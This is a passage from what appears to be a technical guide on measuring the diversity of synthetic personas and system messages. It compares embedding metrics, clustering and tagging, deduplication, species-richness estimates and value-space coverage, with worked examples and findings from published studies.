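| Every pair at similarity 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −5.60 | 1.42 |
| Two copies each of two texts at right angles | 0.67 | 0 | −∞ | 2.00 |
| Three copies of one text, plus one at right angles | 0.50 | 0.25 | −∞ | 1.75 |

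The pool with two copies each of two texts has the highest mean distance in the table, although half of it is redundant. Four of its six pairs contain both texts, and their large distances outweigh the zeros from the two identical pairs. The problem persists at any size. If half of a pool of 10,000 messages are copies of one text and half are copies of another whose embedding is at right angles to the first, the mean distance is still about 0.5. Real pools rarely contain so many exact copies, but two tight groups of lightly reworded messages would have nearly the same effect. The nearest-neighbor distance and the Vendi score both detect the repetition.

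When the Vendi score uses cosine similarity, it can't exceed the number of coordinates in the embedding, because a space with d coordinates has room for only d directions at right angles. The popular small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384 coordinates, so a pool of 200,000 system messages can score at most 384. The "effective number" is therefore useful for comparing pools, but not for estimating how many kinds of message a large pool contains.

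The Vendi score also depends on the size of the pool. Four texts with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 score 2.93, while a hundred such texts score about 19.4, even though the mean distance is 0.5 in both cases. Dividing the score by the number of texts doesn't correct for this, since the result is 0.73 for the four texts and 0.19 for the hundred. Measures that add up distances also grow with the pool.

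### What the embedding records

All of these formulas take the similarity matrix or the embeddings as given. If the embedding model places two messages close together because both concern tax law, no later step can detect that one asks for bluntness and the other for tact.

Topic usually has a strong influence on embedding similarity. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents come up with research ideas, compared two sets of papers on the same subfield, one curated and one that an agent had found on its own. Only about 3% of the papers were in both sets, yet the sets' average embeddings had a similarity of 0.868, close to the 0.884 between two random halves of a single topic's papers. Sets on different topics scored 0.206. The comparison therefore detected almost nothing except topic. Averaging was part of the problem, because a measure based on nearest neighbors did distinguish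 the two sets.

Occupations and the subjects of user requests are likely to dominate the distances between personas or system messages in the same way. Even if the Multifaceted Collection held only a few kinds of message, its messages would be widely scattered in most embeddings, because the user requests behind them cover so many subjects.

Changing the embedding model doesn't necessarily help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance reflects differences of approach between solutions to math problems. With two general-purpose embedding models and two designed for code, cosine distance picked up coarse surface differences but was unreliable for distinguishing approaches.

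Opposite instructions are an even harder case, because embedding models learn largely from context. "Gentle" and "blunt" occur in much the same contexts, so "be gentle" and "be blunt" may well end up close together. Direct measurements of this on system messages are hard to find. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It had a model reason from the viewpoints of several roles and tried to score how much their opinions differed by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs of opinions. It dropped this measure because the embeddings were too sensitive to wording and missed differences of meaning. The evidence is weak, since the paper reports no figures for the comparison. Its formula also labels cosine similarity as a distance, so a higher "diversity" score would mean more similar opinions.

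Adding detail to personas can lower an embedding-based diversity score. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. In nearly all the models tested, the persona embeddings moved closer together as the descriptions grew. The paper uses distance as a proxy for differences in behavior and concludes that richer personas can reduce diversity. The distances alone don't establish this, because two personas with five attributes can differ in more respects than two with only age and gender and still lie closer together, for instance if their descriptions share more standard phrasing. It is therefore risky to compare the mean distance of a pool of one-line personas with that of a pool of full profiles.

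Length affects embedding scores as well as lexical ones. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts on four tasks, from three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They used a regression to separate the effect of length from those of the task, the model and the randomness of its word choices. Longer answers generally had a lower mean pairwise distance, although the relation was not linear. A likely reason is that an embedding summarizes a longer text in the same few hundred numbers, which blurs the differences between answers.

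*PersonaHate* compared its persona-based hate speech with an older dataset. For each of 34 targeted groups, it took up to 200 texts from each dataset and computed the mean pairwise distance within each sample. The persona-based texts scored higher for 32 groups, all but atheists and women. Comparing texts about the same target removes much of the influence of topic, and capping the samples keeps their sizes similar. The persona-based texts are longer on average, which would tend to lower their score, so length probably doesn't explain their higher scores. But a mean distance can't rule out clusters of near-copies in either dataset.

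Most embedding models have a maximum input length, and any text beyond it has no effect on the embedding. If long system messages share an opening and state the user's preferences near the end, the embeddings may not reflect those preferences. A common workaround is to embed each message in chunks and average the results, but averaging again makes the differences between messages harder to detect.

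Measuring style instead of meaning can reverse a conclusion about diversity. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) released a Python tool that computes 22 measures and lets the user choose an embedding for meaning or one for style. They applied it to about 800 essays by people and about 800 by language models on the same topics.

| Measure | Meaning, human | Meaning, model | Style, human | Style, model |
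|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The two sets are about equally diverse in meaning, but the human essays vary far more in style. Reporting only one of these comparisons would be accurate but misleading. Applying a style embedding to the system messages is a poor way to measure the variety of tones a pool requests, because the embedding captures how a message is written, and a politely worded message can ask for rudeness. Style embeddings are better suited to the answers.

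Outliers affect some measures much more than others. The diameter, which is the largest distance between any two texts, depends entirely on one pair. In a small pool, a single outlier can also raise the mean distance. The pool with three copies and one unrelated text has the same mean distance as four evenly spaced texts. But in a pool with 99 copies and one outlier at right angles to them, the mean is only 0.02. Outliers become a problem again when a developer selects texts for distance, which is why Moon and colleagues' far-apart persona sets consisted of outliers.

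### A benchmark of 21 measures

Researchers usually propose an embedding measure and apply it without testing what it detects. Su and colleagues tested their 21 measures on data whose diversity they controlled. They distinguished three components of diversity: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items divide among the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from one another).

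For each component, they built a series of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component increased. The variety series went from 10 to 50 kinds. The balance series had 50 kinds throughout and went from a dataset in which one kind made up half the items to an even split. The disparity series also had 50 kinds throughout, drawn from 10 broader groups in the first dataset and 50 in the last. A measure's score was the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the true ordering, averaged over five random versions. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering and −1 a reversed one.

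Su and colleagues ran these experiments once on simulated data and once on sentences from Wikipedia. The simulated items were clouds of random points in a 384-dimensional space, so no embedding model was involved. For the Wikipedia sentences, topics such as anthropology served as the kinds, and broader domains such as the humanities served as the groups. The main text results use embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

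The benchmark sorts the measures into four families by how they calculate the score. The table gives the best measure in each family on the Wikipedia sentences, averaged over the three components.

| Family | What it uses | Best measure on text | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distances between pairs | Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.82 |
| Geometry | Size or shape of the cloud of points | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
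| Distribution | How evenly the pool spreads out | Vendi score | 0.77 |
| Graph | A network that links all the texts | Graph entropy | 0.88 |

Cluster inertia is the sum of the squared distances from each text to the center of its cluster, after the texts are sorted into a fixed number of clusters (200 here). Convex hull volume, the size of the smallest convex region around all the points, did worst overall. NovelSum and G-Vendi, which are meant to predict how useful data will be for training, were not among the 21 measures.

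No measure responded to only one component, so you can't tell from a higher score which kind of diversity has increased. Six measures ordered the simulated data almost perfectly on all three components, but none did so on real text. The log-determinant, for example, had a perfect score for disparity on the simulated data but only 0.24 on text. Disparity was the hardest component on both simulated data and text.

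Mean pairwise distance was one of the six measures that did well on simulated data, but its average score on text was only about half as high. It is weak at detecting variety partly because adding topics affects few pairs. With 10 equally common topics, about 10% of pairs share a topic, and with 50 topics about 2% do. Going from 10 topics to 50 therefore changes only about 8% of pairs from same-topic to different-topic, and the resulting shift in the mean is hard to distinguish from noise. Nearest-neighbor distance is more sensitive because each topic has 1,000 sentences in the first case and only 200 in the second, so a sentence's closest neighbor tends to be further away when there are 50 topics.

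Su and colleagues also repeated the text version with other embedding models. With a style embedding, the measures couldn't detect diversity of topic, as one would expect. It is more troubling that results also differed between embeddings for meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong on balance but weak on variety with E5, which is similar in size to the Qwen3 model. Graph entropy's score for disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3.

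They recommend against using mean pairwise distance at all. For variety, they suggest nearest-neighbor distance or MST dispersion, which is the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. They recommend graph entropy for balance and MST dispersion for disparity, though they call it only the best option available for disparity. When no single component matters most, they favor graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score. The same research group's *emb-diversity* tool still includes mean pairwise distance among its three defaults because that measure is so widely used.

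The recommendation of graph entropy needs a caveat, because the measure cannot detect when all the distances in a pool shrink by the same proportion. For each text, it scales the distances to all other texts so that they add up to 1 and computes the entropy of the result. It then sums these entropies over the pool. The scaling removes the size of the distances, so the score reflects only how even they are. Four texts with a pairwise similarity of 0.5 and four with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 both have a graph entropy of 4 × log 3, or about 4.39, while their Vendi scores are 2.93 and 1.42. The benchmark has no series in which all distances shrink proportionally.

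Graph entropy values cluster near the maximum. In a trial of *emb-diversity*, 1,000 lines of news had a graph entropy of 6,898.4, and 1,000 lines from news, scientific abstracts, GitHub and YouTube had 6,902.2. The maximum for 1,000 texts is about 6,906.8. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 203 on the same data, though some of that rise was to be expected because the team added the sources in order of their internal diversity. The Vendi score therefore looks like the better default for a pool of system messages. In the benchmark, it also took only about 3% as long to compute as mean pairwise distance.

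The benchmark is a limited guide to persona pools. Its texts are single sentences of 100 to 300 characters, and a manual check found that about 18% of them are not really about their assigned topic. Su and colleagues used Qwen3 embeddings of the topic names to choose topics that were far apart, which may be one reason most measures did better with Qwen3. The most important limit is that the benchmark only tests differences in topic, so a measure that counts Wikipedia topics well may still fail to detect whether messages specify different values.

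### Why some studies find stable rankings

Other researchers have found that their conclusions held when they changed the embedding model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, compared six ways of generating scientific ideas, including several in which copies of a model debate one another. They computed Vendi scores for sets of five outputs under five embedding models. The ranking under one of these, MiniLM, had an average correlation of 0.93 with the rankings under the other four, and the team's own method came first under all five.

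The scores themselves changed with the embedding model. That method scored 3.04 with MiniLM and 1.86 with BGE-base. For five texts with every pair equally similar, these scores correspond to similarities of about 0.58 and 0.82. The most diverse method under BGE-base scored lower than the least diverse method under MiniLM, which scored 2.47. Some embedding models assign higher similarities to texts in general than others do, so a score means little without the name of the model.

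Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared the diversity of research proposals from five kinds of simulated team, using an OpenAI embedding and an open-source one. Their reported Vendi scores rank the teams in the same order under both embeddings except for one swap, though they describe the two orders as identical. Teams of mixed seniority scored higher than teams without roles under the OpenAI embedding (6.08 against 5.57) but slightly lower under the open-source one (4.131 against 4.141). The most and least diverse teams were the same under both.

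These results look more reassuring than the benchmark's partly because both studies include one condition that is well ahead of the rest, and a large gap survives most changes of embedding. Rankings are less stable when scores are close. Four of the six methods in Nguyen and colleagues' study had MiniLM scores between 2.54 and 2.61, and most of the changes in rank involved those methods. Both studies also compare outputs on the same topics, so topic differences between the sets matter less than they would between two arbitrary pools.

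The studies also differ from the benchmark in that they check whether embedding models agree with each other, while the benchmark checks whether a measure agrees with a known truth. General-purpose embedding models are trained in similar ways and probably share weaknesses, so five of them could agree and all fail to detect a difference in values.

Human judgments would help settle this, but the evidence so far is modest. In Nguyen and colleagues' pilot, human annotators and the Vendi score agreed on which of two sets was more diverse for 88% of 40 queries. However, the annotators judged the team's method more diverse for 35 queries, and it had the higher Vendi score for 38. At those rates, the two would agree about 84% of the time by chance. In Chen and colleagues' study, five doctoral students compared sets of proposals, and the majority agreed with the Vendi score in 87% of cases and with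 mean pairwise distance in 81%. Each student judged 100 comparisons, so the six-point gap could be chance.

How well a measure tracks human ratings of diversity also depends on the kind of text. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a measure based on the shape of the cloud of embeddings, compared four measures under five embedding models. The new measure tracked human ratings consistently for prompt completions and dialogue replies, but not for stories. None of these tests used system messages or value profiles.

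### Checks to run on a pool

Before reporting an embedding score, a developer can easily repeat the calculation with three or more embedding models from different developers. If the models rank two pools differently by diversity, the difference between the pools is too small or too dependent on the model to support a claim. It is also easy to use more than one formula. The Vendi score and the nearest-neighbor distance work well together because the Vendi score estimates the number of directions in the pool, while the nearest-neighbor distance reveals near-copies. It also helps to read the pairs of texts with the smallest distances.

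Comparisons between pools should use samples of equal size and texts of similar length. Drawing ten random samples of 1,000 messages from each pool and reporting the range of scores shows how much of a difference between pools is due to sampling. Comparisons should also control for topic. For messages tied to user requests, this can mean comparing only messages written for the same request, much as *PersonaHate* compared texts about the same target.

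A score is easier to interpret beside scores for pools whose diversity is known. For example, *AgentIdeaBench* reports a similarity of 0.868, which is hard to interpret without knowing that random halves of one topic score 0.884. For system messages, a developer could get low reference scores from 1,000 paraphrases of one message and from 1,000 copies of that message with different occupations inserted. If the real pool scores no higher than the pool with inserted occupations, its score is no evidence that the messages contain varied instructions.

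The most important check tests the embedding model itself, using sets of three messages that each contain an original, a paraphrase, and a version with one value changed. For the original "Answer at length and be gentle", the paraphrase might be "Give full replies in a kind tone", and the changed version might be "Answer at length and be blunt", which differs by one word but asks for the opposite tone. An embedding that records values should place the original closer to the paraphrase than to the changed version. A developer can write a few hundred such sets, covering each value in the pool, and count how often the embedding does this. A result near 50% is no better than guessing, and one well below that means the embedding mostly follows wording. In either case, no formula applied to those embeddings can show how varied the pool's values are, so the developer will need to label the values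 directly.

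## Clustering, tagging and estimates of missing kinds

A developer can measure how many kinds of message a pool contains by sorting the messages into kinds and then calculating a number from how many messages fall into each. The arithmetic is exact, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sorting.

### Sorting by clusters

Clustering sorts texts by their positions in an embedding space. The most common method, k-means, has four steps:

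1. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program picks k starting points, called centers.
2. The program assigns each text to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average position of its texts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no text changes cluster.

Different starting points can lead to different clusters, so developers usually run the program several times and keep the run with the smallest total squared distance from the texts to their cluster centers.

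The program returns k clusters whether or not the pool has k kinds of text. The silhouette score is a check for real gaps between clusters. If a is a text's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, then

> silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. *PersonaEval* (2026), which tests interactive applications with simulated users, clustered the 50 personas it had selected for each application and got scores of only 0.09 to 0.21. At 0.1, a typical persona is about 10% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. *PersonaEval* therefore uses the clusters only as descriptive groups. In a pool like this, the number of clusters reflects the developer's choice rather than distinct groups among the personas.

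### Sorting by tags

Alternatively, a language model can read each message and list the values it expresses. On the toy pools, this should correct the lexical measures' mistake. A competent tagger would label all four messages in Pool A "gentle" and "thorough", which makes them one kind, and would give each message in Pool B a different pair of tags.

A tagger that is free to invent tags can pick up values nobody expected, but it also invents many names for the same thing. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the intentions behind requests in public instruction datasets. It produced over 100,000 tags, including both "information request" and "request for information". Lu and colleagues first dropped every tag that occurred fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541. Standardizing capitals, punctuation and word endings reduced the number to 7,157, and merging tags with similar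 embeddings reduced it to 6,587. Because the frequency filter came first, it removed rare variants that merging would have added to a common tag.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, tagged the values expressed in a model's replies rather than in system messages. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify the values in the assistant's replies across 308,210 conversations and name each in one to four words, which gave 3,307 values. They then grouped the values with k-means and a second language model, and edited the group names by hand. The resulting hierarchy has 266 groups, 26 broader ones and 5 at the top. They set the number of top-level groups in advance, so the hierarchy isn't evidence that the values naturally fall into five kinds.

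### From kinds to an effective number

Let pᵢ be the share of messages in kind i. The partition entropy is

> H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

and its exponential, e^H with natural logarithms, is an effective number of kinds. The inverse Simpson index is another:

> inverse Simpson = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The sum of squares is the chance that two messages drawn at random (with replacement) belong to the same kind. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

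Suppose a pool has 1,000 messages in ten clusters, one with 910 messages and nine with 10 each. Then

> H = −0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500
>
> effective clusters by entropy = e^0.500 = 1.65
>
> inverse Simpson = 1 ÷ (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.829 = 1.21

Both belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers:

> D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

The order q controls how little the rare kinds count.

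| Order q | What it amounts to | Result for this pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of clusters | 10 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Exponential of the entropy | 1.65 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson index | 1.21 |
| Infinity (as a limit) | 1 ÷ largest share | 1.10 |

It makes sense to report the raw count beside at least one effective number. Here, readers need both the count of ten and the effective number of 1.65 to see that there are nine tiny clusters besides the large one.

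Hill numbers also treat any two kinds as equally different, a shortcoming that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out. So ten clusters that differ slightly in politeness count as much as ten clusters with opposed values. The Vendi score accounts for similarity, and it reduces to the entropy figure of 1.65 if messages have similarity 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) computed partition entropy for many datasets of 10,000 instructions. They divided a source of about 396,000 texts into 1,000 clusters and counted how many texts from each dataset fell into each cluster. Sharing one set of clusters makes the datasets comparable, whereas clustering each dataset separately would have given every dataset 1,000 clusters, however diverse it was. The reported entropies must be in bits, because some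 exceed 6.91, the maximum for 1,000 clusters with natural logarithms. An entropy of H therefore corresponds to an effective number of 2^H clusters.

| Dataset of 10,000 texts | Entropy | Effective clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the source | 9.80 | 891 |
| 5,000 texts, two copies of each | 9.72 | 843 |
| Sample of Dolly | 7.83 | 228 |
| Texts with the largest total distance to all others | 6.52 | 92 |
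| 100 texts, 100 copies of each | 6.50 | 91 |

Half of the second dataset is redundant, but its effective number is only 5% lower than that of the random sample. Both copies of a text fall in the same cluster, so each cluster's share of the texts hardly changes. Partition entropy therefore detects duplicates poorly unless there are very many. It is much better at detecting an uneven selection. The texts chosen for their distance from everything else had a higher mean pairwise distance than the random sample (0.789 against 0.634), but they were spread over the clusters about as unevenly as 100 texts copied 100 times.

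Dolly's low figure is harder to interpret because Dolly's texts weren't part of the source, and k-means assigns a text to the nearest cluster even if it resembles nothing there. A dataset with many kinds of text that the source lacks could score as low as a repetitive one.

### What changes the count

Splitting a large cluster can greatly increase the effective number of clusters. If the cluster of 910 messages is split into ten clusters of 91, the effective number for the same pool rises from 1.65 to 13.4 by entropy, and from 1.21 to 11.9 by inverse Simpson. k-means tends to make such splits as k grows, because dividing a large, loose cluster usually reduces the total squared distance more than separating small clusters does.

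The embedding matters too. In Yang and colleagues' results, a sample of Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions, has about 490 effective clusters with embeddings from LLaMA-3-8B and about 400 with embeddings from Qwen-2.5-7B. The five public datasets they sampled come out in the same order under both, so the ranking looks sturdier than the counts. (It is also possible to cluster texts by the training gradients they produce, which avoids text embeddings altogether.)

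Tagging requires a similar choice about how fine the tags should be. The Multifaceted Collection includes descriptions of readers who know basic Rust and of readers who know basic SQL. These are two kinds under fine tags and one kind under a tag such as "beginner programmer". Either works, but the coarser tag is better for a developer who wants to vary how much an answer explains, because the programming language only changes the topic.

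A more serious problem is that clustering may group messages by the wrong property. Occupation tends to dominate embedding distances, so the 6 million personas in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* would probably cluster largely by job.

 

Suppose a pool has 400 messages, 100 for each combination of two jobs (beekeeper and tax lawyer) and two tones (gentle and blunt). With k = 2, the program will probably separate the beekeepers from the lawyers. The effective number is then 2, the same as if the program had separated the tones, so you can't tell from the score that the clusters ignore tone.

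Labeling a sample can reveal this. People, or a second model from another developer, label a few hundred messages for occupation and for the behavior requested, without seeing the clusters. The developer then compares each set of labels with the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two groupings agree that a pair of texts belongs together or apart. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, it would be 1 for occupation and about 0 for tone. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) used the index to compare clusters of simulated survey respondents with clusters of the real ones. The better settings reached only about 0.6 to 0.7 even on the best topic, family and household.

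Tags need a similar test, and the published checks are weaker than they look. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 judged the tags correct for 96.1% of requests and 86.6% of tags consistent in meaning across requests. Three people reviewed 40 cases and by majority vote found no errors, but they agreed only moderately on whether tags were correct (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues' reviewers accepted the assistant's value tags in 98.8% of 80 conversations, with no test of agreement between reviewers. They were also judging tags the model had already supplied, and accepting a reasonable tag is easier than coming up with the same one independently. A count of kinds requires independent agreement, because each inconsistency in naming can add a kind that doesn't exist.

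### Near-duplicate removal in Persona Hub

Developers often remove near-copies before they count anything. Ge and colleagues' first pass over Persona Hub used MinHash, a quick way to estimate what share of the words in two texts is common to both:

> overlap = distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text

A hash function turns every word into a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts share a smallest number equals their overlap. Ge and colleagues kept a signature of 128 such numbers per persona, estimated overlap from the share that matched, and treated 0.9 as the threshold for a duplicate. After the second pass, which compared embeddings, and some simple quality filters, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold, such as 0.5, for developers who need only about a million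 personas.

The first pass removes very little beyond exact copies. If two personas have 10 distinct words each and share 9, their overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, and both are kept. If they have 20 distinct words each and share 19, their overlap is 19 ÷ 21, or just over 0.90, and one is removed.

Neither pass affects how evenly the pool is divided among kinds. Suppose 91% of a pool are software engineers with different specialties and nine other occupations have 1% each. If no two descriptions exceed the similarity threshold, the filter removes nothing, and the effective number of occupations stays at 1.65. The filter would also keep all of Pool A, although all its messages ask for the same behavior. This may partly explain why Kambhatla and colleagues found prompts based on Persona Hub more repetitive than human-written ones, even though the personas had been through both passes.

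For system messages, the filter can also delete variety that the developer wants. Two 30-word messages that are identical except that one has "gentle" where the other has "blunt" have an overlap of about 0.94, so the filter would discard one, even though their instructions are opposite. A developer can prevent this by tagging the messages first and removing near-copies only when their tags match.

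### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

A count covers only the messages generated so far. Statisticians have long used the things that appear only once or twice in a sample to estimate what the sample is missing. I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted later took a similar approach to Shakespeare's known writings, treating them as a sample and words as the species.

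Suppose a tagger gives each of 1,000 messages one tag and uses 200 different tags, of which 60 occur once and 30 occur twice. Let n be the number of messages, f₁ the number of tags seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate is

> chance that the next message has a new tag = f₁ ÷ n = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

The estimate works because the next message should be in nearly the same position as the last of the 1,000 messages in a random order. That last message has a tag that no other message has only if the tag occurs once in the pool, and the chance of that is 60 in 1,000. If messages carry several tags each, the same ratio estimates the average number of new tags per message.

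Chao1 estimates the total number of tags. If S is the number seen so far, then

> Chao1 = S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 200 + 3,600 ÷ 60 = 260

The second term estimates the number of unseen tags. It would be about right if all the rare tags were equally common. If twice as many tags were then seen once as seen twice, each rare tag would appear once per 1,000 messages on average, and about as many tags would be missed as were seen exactly once. Real tags differ in frequency, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing, so the true total is usually higher. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains that Chao1 needs no assumption about how the frequencies are distributed, but gives only a minimum.

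Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied both estimates to something close to system messages: short pieces of prompt, such as "no filler words", that language models had proposed to improve performance on a task. Whether the number of kinds looked finite depended on how they defined a kind. When they merged only pieces that shared at least half of their words, nearly every piece was its own kind, and the estimated chance of a new kind stayed near 100%. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 kinds for one task to about 550 for another.

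The estimated totals were also unstable. For a question-answering task, three runs combined gave an estimate of 337, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. One reason is that the models proposed items in batches. The formulas assume independent draws, and a model with its earlier items in context is likely to avoid repeating them. Many pools of personas have the same problem, because developers often ask for ten or twenty at once.

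Cleaning the data first can ruin both estimates. Removing near-duplicates turns tags seen twice into tags seen once. In the extreme case, a filter leaves one message for each of the 200 tags, and the estimated chance of a new tag becomes 100%. Dropping rare tags lowers the estimates instead. Lu and colleagues' filter removed every tag that occurred only once in their data, so the Good-Turing estimate would be zero. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues removed values found in only one or a few conversations, so the estimate for their 3,307 values would also be zero. A developer should therefore merge different names for the same value, keep the rare tags, and calculate the estimates before removing any messages.

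Even a careful estimate describes only what the same generator would produce with the same prompt. In Spangher and colleagues' study, the total of 337 came from Qwen3-8B, and a stronger model gave 1,061 for the same task. If a generator produced only 40 values and used each of them often, no tag would be rare after 1,000 messages. The chance of a new tag would be 0%, a perfect score, and Chao1 would be 40, even if people care about many other things.

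Language models do repeat themselves in this way, at least in conversation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), groups of three model instances talked for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. Their vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning stayed close to where it started, with an average cosine distance of 0.19 between the first ten rounds and the last 500. A generator like this would seem to produce new kinds endlessly if fine tags followed its wording, while coarse tags would soon suggest that every kind had been seen.

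To find values outside a generator's range, a developer needs messages from another source, such as a different model or real users. A pool with a Good-Turing estimate of zero could still lack a value that 5% of users' requests express.

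## Coverage of a value space

To find out which values a pool lacks, a developer needs something outside the pool to compare it with. One option is to define a space of possible profiles in advance and calculate what percentage of it the pool covers. That percentage depends on the axes of the space, how each text is placed in it, and what counts as covered.

### Choosing the axes

When the axes are length and manner, Pool A fills one of the four cells and Pool B fills all four. If the only axis were occupation, Pool A's four messages would have four different positions and Pool B's would have none, because none of Pool B's messages mentions a job. Both results are correct, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without the list of axes.

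Psychologists and survey researchers have developed several sets of axes for describing people. Schwartz (2022) lists ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The 19 values that Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured are a finer division of these. The ten values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Independence and novelty are opposite to order and tradition, and personal success is opposite to concern for others.

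Since 1981, the World Values Survey has given a common questionnaire to national samples in over 90 countries, covering religion, democracy, gender equality and well-being. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced such data to two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. The axes explain more than 70% of the variation between countries on ten indicators. But a pool of user profiles has to represent individuals, and two people from the same country can differ in many ways that a comparison of countries leaves out.

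The Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) and Schwartz's values describe what people are like, which is only loosely connected with what they want from an answer. A user who respects tradition may want brief answers or long ones, so a pool could cover Schwartz's whole circle of values without including a single request for brevity. Axes like the ones Lee and colleagues used (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness) are more relevant to training a model to follow system messages.

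A value space can also be defined more loosely, as a list of attributes. *DeepPersona* built a taxonomy of hundreds of human attributes from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT, and reports 32% higher attribute coverage than earlier methods. Counting attributes shows how many kinds of fact the personas include, but not how much they differ on each. If every persona were described as vegetarian, the attribute "diet" would still count as covered.

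### Giving each text a position

The easiest method is to choose a position in the value space first and have a model write a text to fit it. Every text then already has a label, but the label records what the developer requested, which the text may not match. For example, a model asked for a persona with fairly low trust in institutions may well write one with no trust in them at all.

A classifier assigns levels based on the finished text. It can be a language model given a list of levels. Developers can check it against human labels, as they can with tags. The main difficulty is that some texts contain no information about an axis. For example, "a retired beekeeper from Oslo" doesn't indicate a preference for bluntness. If the classifier gives such texts the middle level, they fill the middle cells and raise the coverage figure. A separate "not stated" level prevents this.

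The third method is to have a model play the persona and fill in a questionnaire. Paglieri and colleagues used it for their Persona Generators, programs that write a set of personas for any given subject. In a questionnaire about artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, the persona rates its agreement with statements on a five-point scale, and the average over a group of statements gives its position on an axis such as perceived threat. Some statements are scored in reverse, so a persona that agrees with everything does not end up at an extreme.

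A questionnaire gives every persona a position on every axis, even those the persona's description doesn't mention, because the role-playing model makes up the missing details. The measured coverage therefore depends partly on that model.

### Grid and pairwise coverage

If each axis has a few levels, the simplest measure is the share of cells that have at least one profile:

> grid coverage = occupied cells ÷ all cells

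This works well for two or three axes, but the number of cells grows very quickly. Ten axes with three levels each make 3^10 = 59,049 cells. If 10,000 profiles land in cells uniformly at random, then

> expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/59,049)^10,000 = 15.6%

Coverage could not exceed 16.9% even if no two profiles shared a cell. A random pool would need about 177,000 profiles to cover 95% of the cells. Schwartz's 19 values at three levels give 1.16 billion cells, and a random pool the size of Persona Hub would fill about 58% of them.

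Many of the empty cells aren't worth filling. Schwartz stresses that values guide action through their relative importance, so a profile that rates all ten values high, or all ten low, expresses no priorities. In other cells, conflicting values such as power and universalism both rank at the top. These profiles are possible, since Schwartz notes that people pursue competing values at different times and in different settings, but they are probably uncommon.

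Pairwise coverage sets an easier target:

> pairwise coverage = pairs of levels that occur together in some profile ÷ all pairs of levels

Ten axes with three levels each form 45 pairs of axes, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 combinations to cover. Every profile covers 45 of them. A hundred random profiles therefore have a better than 99% chance of covering all 405, although they occupy at most 0.2% of the cells.

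A smaller example shows how complete pairwise coverage can leave out many combinations. These four profiles use three axes with two levels each:

| Length | Manner | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Gentle | Formal |
| Brief | Blunt | Casual |
| Long | Gentle | Casual |
| Long | Blunt | Formal |

Every pair of levels from different axes occurs once, so pairwise coverage is 100%, but half of the eight possible combinations are missing, including the one that is brief, blunt and formal. Length and manner together determine the register in these profiles, so a model trained only on them could get the register right every time without learning to follow the instruction about it.

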